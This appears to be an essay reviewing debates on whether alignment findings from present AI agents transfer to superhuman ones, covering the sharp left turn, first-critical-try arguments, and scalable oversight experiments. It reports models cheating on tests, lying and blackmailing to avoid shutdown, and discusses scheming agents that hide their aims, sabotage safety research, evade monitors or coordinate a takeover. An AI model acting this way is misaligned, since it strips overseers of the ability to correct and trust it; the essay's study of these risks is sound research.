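OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* studies alignment midtraining, an added stage of training on documents meant to shape a model's inclinations. The documents affected the model's behaviour in tests close to the training material. On more realistic tests of chat and agent tasks, the effect faded, and a model trained on aligned documents scored about the same as one trained on misaligned documents. This weakens the hope that a little early training in good values will spread by itself. The result is not a small-scale sharp left turn, because the effect of the misaligned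 documents faded too and no leap in capability was involved. OpenAI describes the results as early and still hopes that other versions of the method will generalise better.

*Selective Generalization* found a consistent tradeoff between improving a model's capabilities and maintaining its alignment, and adding alignment data to the training mix was not enough to avoid it. The paper cites earlier work on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model only on insecure code made it give wildly misaligned answers in other contexts. These results support a modest form of the third premise, that training a model for something else can erode its alignment, even without a jump in capability, unless developers take steps to preserve it.

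So far developers seem to have done that fairly well. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, says that most current language models are pretty well aligned, despite some issues. This is one person's judgement, and the title shows that the writer does not expect present success to settle the matter. Still, models have so far become much more capable without the collapse in alignment that would be expected if the sharp left turn came very early.

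Byrnes tries to reconcile Soares and Millidge by asking how the AI learns. He says scientific progress requires people to repeatedly generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. Pope's account of culture covers how ideas spread, but he says little about selection and accumulation. In mathematics and programming, a machine can often select good ideas by checking a proof or running a test. In other fields, people rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea fits together, which improves with practice.

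If people carry out part of this cycle, they see each new idea as it arises and can judge it. Millidge's argument then applies, because human preferences develop along with the AI's options. If an AI runs the whole cycle alone, it repeatedly changes its own concepts and opportunities, and its motives have to stay intact in situations that no human has judged. Such an AI can find out that a theory is false by running a physical experiment, but it has no similar way to learn from nature that a goal is wrong.

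The reconciliation makes the dispute depend on supervision, which people can choose and measure. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic. He doubts that people will remain in the cycle once AI can manage without them, and he is unsure whether an obedient AI would apply its inventiveness only to the assigned problem or also use it to find new ways of satisfying its own drives. In January 2025, before agents began to work for long stretches with little supervision, he wrote that no public model had the full cycle to any significant degree. He expects a future change in training to supply it.

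### Separating the claims

Some of the confusion comes from treating the sharp left turn as a single prediction. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides it into three main claims. The first is that capabilities generalise to many domains. The second is that alignment methods that used to work fail during the transition. The third is that people cannot intervene, because they either do not notice in time or notice but cannot find a remedy. The paper treats as optional the further claims that capabilities in all domains generalise together and that they do so abruptly. Either would increase the danger.

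This division makes the second premise of the numbered version partly unnecessary. A gradual gain could still defeat the old methods if developers failed to replace them, so much of the threat would remain even if Pope were entirely right about the speed of the human jump. The division also makes explicit, as the numbered version does not, that broken safeguards lead to catastrophe only if people cannot repair them. The Qwen Team's advice to keep rebuilding checks as models improve assumes that they can. Speed matters mainly because it leaves less time for repair, although a separate argument, based on the first test in which failure would be catastrophic, does not require a jump in capability.

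Krakovna and colleagues also suggest how an abrupt change could follow from smooth progress. An AI might improve steadily at many skills but lack one it needs to make full use of them. If it then came to understand its own situation, including how its developers train and deploy it, it could suddenly use everything it already knew to plan. Or developers might give a model a memory that grows until it passes a critical point, after which alignment methods that had seemed to work would stop working.

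The abilities involved in a sharp left turn might also arrive at different times. A commenter on Soares's post asks why an AI should learn to pursue goals coherently, which would include resisting shutdown, at the same time as it learns to solve scientific problems. The two abilities may share a deep structure, as matter and energy do. But someone who knew before the industrial revolution that matter and energy are equivalent might have wrongly predicted that abundant energy would soon let people create abundant matter, because the conversion takes so much energy. If scientific skill comes well before coherent goals, people could get much of their research help from systems that still accept correction.

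Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda, in *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming* (2022), argue that researchers could detect some changes in advance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, including answers it almost never gives. The probability of a deceptive or power-seeking answer may therefore rise steadily as models get larger, long before the behaviour appears in their output. Schaeffer and colleagues later made a similar point about abilities in general.

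This is a practical way to test the claim that the turn will be abrupt, and it gives developers time to try out remedies. But researchers have to know which answers to look for. The test would also miss gains that build up in an agent's notes and tools while it works, because they would not show up in a comparison of newly trained models. And researchers could learn that a dangerous ability is coming and still not know whether present alignment methods will work once it arrives.

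Much also depends on how capable AI is when the first turn happens. *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* argues that researchers can study turns in weak models, and might even provoke them by putting those models in environments that encourage their alignment to fail. If turns occur only near human level, the essay warns, nobody will get to study deceptive alignment (a misaligned system behaving well until it no longer has to) in practice. A small turn in a present agent would be a valuable warning, since it would give Soares's theory its first example from AI.

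### Is general intelligence all or nothing?

Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, which is a reason to expect that small turns will not happen. Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer perform any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A machine that falls just short of Turing completeness lacks this ability entirely. In Ruthenis's view, a generally intelligent mind can form new concepts for any environment and use them to pursue a goal, while a system without general intelligence can only select from a stock of learned routines, perhaps an enormous one, and adapt them in known ways.

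If so, findings about present agents concern the wrong sort of system. A monitor that recognises familiar patterns of deception would miss one the agent had just invented. A trained reflex against harmful plans would respond only to the kinds of harm it already covered. Ruthenis accepts that the first general system might be too weak to take over the world, which seems to leave time for experiments. But old routines would still produce most of its behaviour, so researchers would learn to control those routines. Their methods would appear to work until the general component became dominant.

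The comparison with Turing completeness can also support the opposite conclusion. A commenter on the post points out that very simple systems are Turing complete and that there is no higher level beyond that threshold. General intelligence might be just as easy to reach, in which case neural networks may have passed the threshold decades ago and today's agents are already the right kind of system to study. The commenter also notes that logic, planning, strategy games and language all once seemed to require some general core, until engineers managed them piece by piece. Another participant accepts that universality may be all or nothing but expects the underlying skills to improve smoothly, with no jump in ability when a system reaches the threshold.

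Ruthenis replies that people seem able to understand how any animal achieves what it does. If there were no true generality, Ruthenis says, we would expect to see animals succeed in ways that baffle us. This is weak evidence, because people might easily overlook a strategy they could not understand.

The post's description of language models is also dated. It predates reasoning models and long-running agents, and it relied partly on an impression that models offered only variations on known ideas. Ruthenis said that inventing a new field of science on request would prove generality, but added that only an AI already capable of defeating humanity could do it. Weaker evidence would be ambiguous, since a large stock of routines can imitate generality. The post proposes watching a model's internal workings closely enough during training to catch the general component as it forms. Until someone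 can do that, the all-or-nothing claim is hard to use to predict which findings will transfer.

### An agent trained on long autonomous tasks

Choosing between the two sides' descriptions is hardest for an agent trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that take many hours. The agent plans, runs experiments, drops approaches that fail and keeps notes on the rest. People read little of its work, and a program checks the final result.

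Pope's description fits how the agent acquires its abilities. The developers choose the tasks, adjust the model after each batch of attempts and can change the reward if they dislike the results. None of this was possible in evolution, and apes were never told what they were being selected for. The model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it has concepts such as honesty and permission before reinforcement learning starts.

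The reward fits Soares's third premise better. An agent with false beliefs about the code will usually fail the check, so training corrects them. But an agent that aims only to pass the tests can score as well as one that aims to produce working software. In a follow-up post, Soares considers the objection that every training update slightly shapes what an AI aims for as well as how it thinks. With this reward, the agent mainly learns to aim at passing the check. Longer tasks may strengthen that lesson. The habits that keep an agent working for ten hours probably come from training that rewarded it for finishing such work, and separate training in good conduct may influence them less.

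Soares replies that many later gains will not come from training updates, just as much of what people can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. An agent on a long task already gains a little this way, since it can learn how an unfamiliar program works and use that knowledge an hour later. If its notes disappear when the task ends, it is like Pope's animal, whose learning dies with it. A developer who lets agents keep their notes and tools, and share them among thousands of copies, removes the bottleneck that Pope considers responsible for the human jump. The effect should be far smaller than his factor of 100,000, because training has already given the model most of what it knows. Still, Pope's explanation gives some reason to watch this accumulation closely, and Krakovna and colleagues describe it as one route to a sharp left turn.

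Researchers could explore this disagreement by letting a trained agent build up notes and tools over thousands of tasks, with little supervision and no change to its parameters. They would periodically test its honesty and obedience in situations that its alignment training had not covered, ideally without the agent recognising the tests. Pope and Millidge would presumably expect it to keep behaving well, apart from faults that ordinary engineering could fix. On Byrnes's account, its behaviour would drift as it relied more on ideas it had worked out alone, and would drift less if people reviewed those ideas as they arose. Soares and Ruthenis would count drift as support for their view, but steady good behaviour would not reassure them much, since both expect an agent to look well behaved until it is far more capable.

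## The argument from a first irreversible test

A second argument against relying on findings from present agents applies even if capability rises smoothly and the sharp left turn never comes, because it concerns which mistakes people can undo. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in their book for a general audience, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book divides AI development into a "before," when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals, and an "after," when it must never try to kill everyone because it would succeed.

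The critical threshold is the level of capability and access at which a misaligned system could permanently take control. Developers who make a mistake below this threshold can retrain the system or switch it off, but after a bad enough mistake above it, nobody can do either. A safety method therefore gets its first real test just when failure becomes irreversible, and any fully faithful rehearsal would carry the same risk as the test. Developers have to extrapolate from systems below the threshold, whether capability reaches it suddenly or over ten years.

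### Why developers cannot rehearse the test

The fullest recent statement of the argument is Yudkowsky's (2026) *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), which draws on the history of space probes. When NASA's engineers built Mars Observer, they had experience from earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but they still lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked into the feed lines over eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not fully reproduce those eleven months. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probe, and that going from a harmless AI to one that could overpower humanity is a much bigger change than going from a test chamber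 into space.

Engineers can repair a system remotely only while they can still reach it. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 engineers sent an update to manage its ageing battery, but it overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. The example is relevant to plans such as Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), which accepts that developers may build a misaligned model and concentrates on catching and fixing the problem. That plan is sensible below the threshold, but above it a misaligned system could deliberately disable the means of correction, as Viking's engineers did by accident.

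Unlike a space probe, an AI can also reason about the test. Yudkowsky points out that lending someone ten dollars does not show whether you can trust them with a billion, because even a thief who gets no cleverer in between can tell which sum is worth stealing. *AGI Ruin* adds that many alignment problems will not appear naturally at safe levels of capability.

Yudkowsky thinks people could solve these problems with a century of work and unlimited retries. The solutions may even turn out to be simple, just as max(x, 0) works far better in neural networks than the sigmoid, the more complicated function that most of them used for decades. But he expects people to reach the threshold before they find such solutions for alignment.

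### What counts as a first critical try

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a "first critical try", where failure is irreversible, is alarming only if there is some reason to think failure reasonably likely. A sip from a new bottle of water is in a sense a critical try, since anyone who swallows deadly poison learns nothing from the mistake, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. For AI, Carlsmith identifies the main reason to expect failure as a separate claim, that people cannot learn enough from similar situations with lower stakes. People did learn enough for the Moon landing, which succeeded the first time.

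Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test of 1954, went worse. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) recalls that the bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, and that the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Experts can evidently extrapolate well or badly to a first full-scale attempt, depending largely on how closely their earlier tests matched it.

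Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AIs gain a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AIs choose to do, since their abilities no longer limit them. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) examines how developers might shape those choices. In a talk on the same material, Carlsmith calls a situation a dangerous input if it gives an AI an option with a non-trivial chance of disempowering humanity, and a safe input otherwise. Developers can train and test AIs on safe inputs, but good behaviour then has to carry over to dangerous inputs on the first try.

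Safe inputs include tests of weaker systems and tests of a system as capable as the one developers plan to deploy, so long as it is confined where it has no route to power. Carlsmith would rather developers raise capability under confinement, study the result at length and only then widen the system's access. This separates the change in the system's abilities from the change in its options, so a finding about a confined superhuman agent has to hold only across the second change, while a finding about a present agent has to hold across both. The ten-dollar loan shows why generalizing even across the change in options may be hard.

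Carlsmith thinks it might be possible to trust an AI that has never had a real chance to take over. He would hand his friend Bob a gun without fear, even though Bob has never had the chance to shoot him, because he knows how Bob and people in general behave. Researchers can observe an AI in far more situations than psychologists can observe a person, so they might come to trust it about as much as they trust people. Carlsmith adds that this may still not be enough, because nobody should give a person the option of taking over the world either.

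Getting the first critical try right is also not enough, because later systems will bring further ones. If try number i carries an independent risk pᵢ, the chance of surviving N tries is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

If each try carries a 1% risk of failure, the chance of surviving 50 tries is about 61%. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay notes that the risk on the nth try has to fall faster than 1/n to avoid eventual failure. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving N tries is only 1/(N + 1). The calculation overstates the danger if an aligned first system helps people align the next, since the tries would then not be independent.

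### Does the argument secretly need a jump?

In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier thinks the claim that humanity gets only one shot depends on an unstated assumption that superintelligence will be so different from existing AIs that studying them can teach us nothing. She argues that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Collier reports that Yudkowsky denies relying on a fast takeoff, but she thinks he does rely on one. She finds it very hard to believe that, without some radical discontinuity, disaster is certain or every attempt to prevent it must fail.

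The alignment researcher Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that how many attempts people get is a separate question from how different the systems are. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers spot so late that engineers have only one chance to deflect it, even though what they already know about spacecraft is relevant. He thinks work on present systems is useful but insufficient. People would learn something from an AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

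Harms's asteroid comparison does not quite fit a critical try, in which the attempt itself prevents further attempts. As another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observes, an asteroid sets a deadline, and with enough warning engineers could launch one mission, watch the result and launch another. Slower AI progress would give people more time to prepare, but would not make the first serious failure above the threshold any easier to survive.

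Yudkowsky's example of a gradual but irreversible failure is the fall of France in 1940. German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to learn from the first and rebuild its defences before the rest arrived. A commenter points out that Germany's attack was also a single try, and it worked. The example therefore shows that gradual events can happen too fast for people to correct their mistakes, but not that first attempts usually fail.

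Collier later told Harms that she had gone too far in tying the argument to "FOOM", an explosive process in which AIs improve themselves until one surpasses all of humanity. She still holds that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first AGI differs radically from earlier systems. Her suspicion has some basis. In the book's story, a company's new model is far more capable than its staff realise, although Harms points out that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately gave it little ability to improve itself. *The Problem*, a summary by their Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also says that human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. The best-known advocates of the one-test argument also expect this rapid rise, so readers can easily confuse the two beliefs.

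*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, asks what else could be discontinuous. The best answer is the stakes, so Harms is right that the argument needs no jump in capability. But Collier is right that a claim of near-certain disaster needs more support. Anyone who makes that claim must also show that evidence from below the threshold will mislead people, either because the stronger system is a different kind of system or because the same kind of system behaves differently once it has better options.

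Much of the dispute has been about whether Yudkowsky denies that people can learn anything from weaker systems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, accuses him of often confusing "you have to get it right on the first critical try" with "you can't learn anything before it". Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he has always asked whether people will learn enough. One participant concludes that the disagreement is about how much of what people learn will transfer, and that analogies with space probes and wars cannot settle that. That seems right, so studies of transfer between real AI systems are more useful to this dispute than another historical comparison.

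### Failures between a privacy leak and a catastrophe

The alignment researcher Boaz Barak objects that even if the last test is irreversible, many reversible ones may come before it. He makes this argument in the discussion of his post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. At present, an attacker might plant text that tricks an agent into leaking private data. Barak sees many intermediate stages between that kind of failure and one that kills everyone. In cybersecurity, for instance, AI might match a leading expert, then a leading team of hackers, and then the most capable states. At each stage, researchers could see which alignment methods still worked.

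Barak was responding to another analogy, in which a town tests a man called Bob as a mock dictator and then makes him the actual dictator of a country. He answers that with AI there will be many generations of Bobs. They started with short coding tasks and will move on to the work of an intern, then a senior employee, then a manager of other Bobs, and perhaps eventually a real mayor. He expects their mistakes to have real consequences at every stage, so some of the evidence will come from real work as well as rehearsals.

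Barak expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually between generations and to become visible well before superintelligence. For it to stay hidden, a model would have to care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors and wait for a later generation to act, which he finds implausible. He does not predict success, because he believes that current alignment methods will not scale and that people could ignore a series of growing disasters. But he expects the harm from AI to rise roughly exponentially on the way to any catastrophe, which would give plenty of warning.

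Other participants doubted that lessons from these failures would apply to an irreversible one. A developer might fix privacy leaks, then stop agents from resisting changes to their goals, and still have no direct evidence about an agent that could take over. One participant added that current methods make failures rarer without limiting how bad the worst failure could be. If so, developers could see fewer small incidents even as the worst possible failure became more severe.

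Barak's objection is strong against the idea that people will reach the threshold with only toy experiments behind them. It also implies that serious incidents should become larger or more common before they become irreversible, which researchers can check. If incidents became rarer, the trend would be harder to interpret, since the agents might only have become better at hiding them.

### An agent with nothing to gain yet

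A coding agent that would seize control if it could, but has no realistic way of doing so, may still write good software without tampering with the tests and accept being switched off, because misbehaving would only get it retrained. Its record could look exactly like that of an aligned agent.

Bayes' rule shows how little the record would then be worth. Let A be the hypothesis that the agent is aligned and W the hypothesis that it is waiting. After n clean runs, the odds between them are

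P(A | clean runs) / P(W | clean runs) = [P(A) / P(W)] × [P(clean | A) / P(clean | W)]ⁿ

If both kinds of agent always behave well under test, the last bracket equals 1, and even a million clean runs do not change the odds. Suppose instead that a waiting agent slips once in a thousand runs and an aligned one never does. Then 1,000 clean runs multiply the odds in favour of alignment by about 2.7, and 5,000 multiply them by almost 150. This assumes that the runs are independent and that testers recognise slips. The strength of the one-test argument therefore depends heavily on how often waiting agents slip, which depends partly on how patient and careful they are.

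Weak agents may well make mistakes that expose their misalignment. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay quotes the researcher Sam Marks, who notes that AIs may try to deceive people before they can do it competently. A misaligned agent also cannot rehearse a takeover, so it may misjudge its chances and act too early. Catching it would give people a valuable warning, but a commenter doubts that one failed attempt would lead them to prevent all later ones.

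In the discussion of Barak's post, another participant describes a harder case. Suppose AIs can reliably hide their plans above some capability level X, but can take over only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study scheming (a misaligned AI hiding its aims until it can act on them) only in systems below X, and their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. Systems just below X would be the most relevant and the hardest to catch. A training method that seemed to remove scheming from them might instead have made them slightly better at concealment, which would be enough to carry them past X. Barak agrees that scheming is among the harder problems to study, but he thinks research on current and upcoming models can still yield useful insights, including that the problem is getting worse.

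Harms raises the possibility that an AI that clearly cannot take over won't think about doing so, because such thoughts don't help it get what it wants. The first AI to put serious effort into scheming might then be the first one that could benefit from it. Even with a perfect lie detector, researchers who examined its predecessors would find no hidden plan, because none would exist. Harms regards this as one possibility among several and thinks the first dangerous AI might also closely resemble current models.

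In Carlsmith's talk, an office worker refrains from embezzling partly because of character and partly because of the security system, the law and the low odds of success. As stealing gets easier, fewer employees are honest enough to resist. For the same reason, a present agent's low rate of misconduct might carry over poorly even to a successor with the same goals.

Researchers could try to separate motives from incentives by offering an agent apparent opportunities to seize power in a setting where it can do no harm. The agent must believe the opportunity is real, so the evidence is weaker if it suspects a test. Carlsmith also suggests deliberately training models to scheme, testing detection methods on them, and using tools that reveal a model's reasoning. Findings about what drives an agent's choices have a better chance of carrying over to superhuman agents than a record of good behavior,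 because an agent waiting for a chance to seize power can also behave well.

### A threshold that many agents cross gradually

The before-and-after picture is easiest to apply to one powerful AI. But the future may contain millions of agents that different companies train and operate, none strong enough to take over alone. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage, which differ in how many agents have to misbehave and how close together.

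| Kind of advantage | What would have to happen | Prospects for avoiding it, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over and needs no help from other AIs | Possible, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | A group of agents is able to work together and chooses to take over | Harder, since people may need some AIs to restrain others |
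| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately within a short period | Harder still, since blocking communication between the agents is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately over a long period | Easier than the short-term kind, since people have time to correct each case |

Suppose that companies hand over their software to AI agents, then their cybersecurity, then the monitoring of other agents. Each step is small, and a company could reverse it if it went badly. After enough steps, the agents together might be able to shut people out. There would still be a first point after which people could not recover from a joint failure, but no particular contract or model release would mark it, and people might pass it without noticing. Carlsmith describes a spectrum of ways to lose control, from a confined AI that escapes and seizes nearly all the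 power it ends up with to a civilisation that has given AIs control of its companies and armies before they go rogue.

Yudkowsky responds to hopes that AIs will police one another by arguing that if the arrangement fails, everyone dies and nobody can try again. That is true, but it does not establish how likely such a failure is. If ten agents with independent motives each had a one in ten chance of joining a takeover, the chance that all ten would join is one in ten billion. If they were copies of one model with the same flaw, the chance that all ten would join could be close to one in ten. Carlsmith adds that events can align the choices of agents that never communicate. A war might make a power grab more likely to succeed for all of them at once, or one agent's open rebellion might persuade others to join. Barak accepts that AIs deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure could cause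 damage up to human extinction if they all turned malicious at the same moment.

A gradual crossing also gives people their best chance to learn. If one agent goes rogue months before the next, they may be able to contain it, find the cause and check other agents for the same fault. Such failures would be much better evidence than a laboratory test because they would involve deployed systems with real power. But they would be less useful to people who depended on the agents too much to withdraw them. The one-test argument is therefore weakest where people can still remove agents as the agents' role grows, and stronger where each handover makes the previous one harder to reverse.

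## The case for learning from one generation of agents to the next

Barak's reply to the one-test argument, that many generations of AI will make correctable mistakes first, is part of a broader case for studying present agents. As premises, it runs like this:

1. Each new system differs only a little from the one before it.
2. Each system's failures become visible while people can still correct them.
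3. A fix that works on one system also works on the next, perhaps after modest changes.
4. A system that people have good reason to trust can help them oversee its successor.

If all four hold, nobody needs a single method that works on both a coding agent of 2026 and a superhuman agent. A finding about present agents only has to transfer to the next generation, where researchers retest it and replace it if it is out of date. A learning round is one cycle of observing a failure, understanding it, fixing it and checking the fix on the next system. The case depends on these rounds continuing to work through every generation up to superhuman agents.

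### Systems in between

In *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit explains why small steps would help. He contrasts a cliff with a slope so steep that it looks like a cliff from a distance. Even on a very steep slope, some systems are partway up. They might be somewhat superhuman in one field but still bad at planning to kill everyone, or they might have started to deceive people without being good at it. Such systems give researchers more than one try. They also make bootstrapping possible, at least in principle, in which people align a system about as capable as themselves and then set up a process that keeps its successors aligned.

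In Kulveit's example, developers constantly test a large model during training on tripwires, which are tasks that tempt it to deceive or betray them. If capability is continuous, the model can't go from very bad at deception to lethal in one training step. At some point it will deceive people clumsily. Developers can then stop training, try remedies and show doubters a real case.

Learning from one generation to the next works only if the tests are fast enough. A commenter imagines a new learning algorithm that takes a model to the level of a preschooler in 24 hours and to superintelligence in the next 24. That path is continuous by Kulveit's definition, but it seems to leave no time to learn. Kulveit answers that the developers would still choose whether to train past human level, and that an earlier, smaller disaster might have taught them to watch closely and stop. Another commenter asks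 how they would know when to stop, since a misaligned AI could pretend to have reached a plateau. Kulveit's answer depends on the developers being careful and the AI being unable to hide its progress, and continuity doesn't guarantee either condition.

Kulveit himself says that continuity does not imply safety. He adds that a gradual takeoff would make politics and ordinary life strange well before superintelligence arrived, so intuitions formed today might no longer apply. Lessons about organisation, such as who has to approve an agent's actions, could then go out of date sooner than lessons about the models.

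### How far earlier findings have carried

Small steps help only if some findings carry over from one step to the next. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2022 that findings often survive even when models change in ways nobody predicted. One of his cases is adversarial examples, discovered in 2013, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a neural network to make mistakes. By 2022, developers had begun pre-training networks on large general datasets, and networks could pick up a task from a few examples. As far as Steinhardt knew, adversarial examples still affected every neural network, and the main remedy was still to train on them, which only partly worked.

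In another case, a later change could have been predicted from a trend. From about 2016, researchers found that pre-trained models needed fewer examples to learn a new task, and that more and better pre-training reduced the number further. Anyone who extrapolated that trend would have expected models that learn from a handful of examples, which developers eventually built.

Steinhardt also draws on biology, where a group of scientists chose to study viruses that infect bacteria because these were the simplest system available. Some colleagues thought the viruses too simple to teach anything about complex organisms, but the group discovered restriction enzymes, which became the foundation of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod later worked out how genes regulate one another in the bacterium *E. coli*, and the essentials also hold in humans. A reader objects that these biologists already knew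 a lot about humans and were looking for mechanisms the two had in common. Aliens who had seen only *E. coli* might conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two. AI researchers are closer to the aliens' position because they have never seen a superhuman agent.

Steinhardt's examples are good evidence that mechanisms can outlast big changes in the systems that have them. They support findings that warn of danger better than findings that reassure, because in the adversarial case a weakness lasted, along with an incomplete remedy. He also accepts that measurement would fail against a deceptive AI much smarter than people, which could alter its internal representations to mislead them. He thinks researchers have to steer training away from ever producing such an AI, so they would have to apply what they learn before one exists.

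### Safeguards that change with the models

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, makes a more recent version of the case in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He was getting nervous in early 2025 because models trained with heavy reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying, and most would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being shut down. Simple remedies then worked better than he had expected. His colleagues made some example data, training scenarios and data for the model that assigns rewards, all aimed at this kind of harmful behaviour by agents. He reports that the measured rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there. He expects the next systems to be incremental improvements on present ones, which would let developers adapt their safeguards as they go.

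The result is encouraging because it lasted beyond one model. But Anthropic presumably trained each later model on similar data. If so, the training recipe carried over, rather than the good behaviour persisting by itself. That is enough for the iterative case, as long as developers can tell when the recipe stops working. Their best overall measure, which Leike calls very imperfect, is automated auditing, in which one AI tries to get the model to misbehave and another judges the transcript.

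Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further. Transformer reports that he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He compares AI to bridge building, where engineers learn from a collapse and build the next bridge better. He thinks developers can recover from many such failures because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. His reasons are that training a model takes a great deal of capital, models improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been extremely smooth.

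In an exchange with Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, Garriga-Alonso presents the handover as a kind of induction. If the current model is aligned, he argues, it can help align the next one. The new model will be less capable than its overseer for most of its training, so the overseer can instil good values early and then only has to preserve them. He takes Claude 3 Opus as the aligned starting point. He says his view would fail if people could no longer check each new model with less and less effort, or if the models' values drifted steadily further apart over the generations.

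The hope that AI will do the later alignment work goes back at least to OpenAI's Superalignment team. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview from his time there, describes a plan to solve the alignment problem within four years by building a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and having it solve the rest. Leike still argues that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than a way to align a superintelligence directly. Because alignment research is their own field, he argues, they will be able to read and understand the model's work.

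That would shorten the distance people have to cover themselves, but they would still have to judge the research. Leike admits that his team has made little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success and include alignment research. He suggests working around the problem by having models try many ideas and repeatedly replicate the most interesting results. A commenter replies that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Research also requires fuzzy judgements throughout, down to which results to plot, so nobody could pick them out and check them all.

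### Ten handovers

Suppose it takes ten handovers, each from one trusted generation to the next, to get from present agents to superhuman ones. As with repeated critical tries, the chances multiply. If each handover has a 95% chance of succeeding if all the earlier ones did, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real ones.

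The chance of success may change from one handover to the next. Success might make later handovers safer, because people learn from each round and gain a better overseer. If the risk of failure starts at 5% and halves every time, the chain succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 60% if the risk stays at 5%. But small errors might also build up unnoticed, as in the drift that worries Garriga-Alonso. If the risk starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point at each handover, the chain succeeds about 57% of the time, slightly less often than with a constant 5% risk.

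Failures can also share a cause. If each handover has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed could be anywhere from 50%, if no two failures ever coincide, to 95%, if one hidden fact about the training method determines every outcome, so that all ten succeed or fail together. A common cause therefore raises the chance that every handover succeeds, but it also means that a failure is likely to affect every later generation and every backup that depends on the same method.

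The calculation so far treats a failed handover as final, but learning in rounds is meant to let people catch a failure and try again. If 5% of handovers go wrong and people catch and repair nine in ten of those, the chance that all ten handovers end well rises to about 95%. If they catch and repair only half, it is about 78%. The plan in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* to catch and fix misalignment depends on this repair rate staying high.

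Hubinger's main worry in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is that a misaligned model would sabotage safety research. A model too weak to seize power could help design its successor, align that successor to itself instead of to people, and leave any takeover to a later generation. One undetected failure would then undo the benefits of a trusted overseer, because the overseer would itself be misaligned. Small steps between generations protect against this only if people can detect the sabotage.

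### How oversight fares as the gap widens

Scalable oversight is the use of weaker overseers, including weaker AIs, to supervise stronger systems. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often it would work. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to detect or stop a Houdini that is trying to evade it. From the results they gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in skill into odds:

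P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Here E_H is the Houdini's rating at the game and E_G is the Guard's. Engels and colleagues then plotted each rating against the model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line and level off when there is nothing more to gain. A simple counting game produced roughly that pattern.

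They also studied the nested version of oversight that Garriga-Alonso has in mind, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is again the product of the chances at each step. Adding a step makes each contest more even but adds another chance to fail. The table gives their estimates for a final system 400 points more capable than the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game. With a gap that size on Chatbot Arena, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

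| Game | The Guard's task | Side that gained more from general capability | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to find the one secret killer among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge hears two AIs argue opposite answers and picks one | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden fault that another model put in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
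| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

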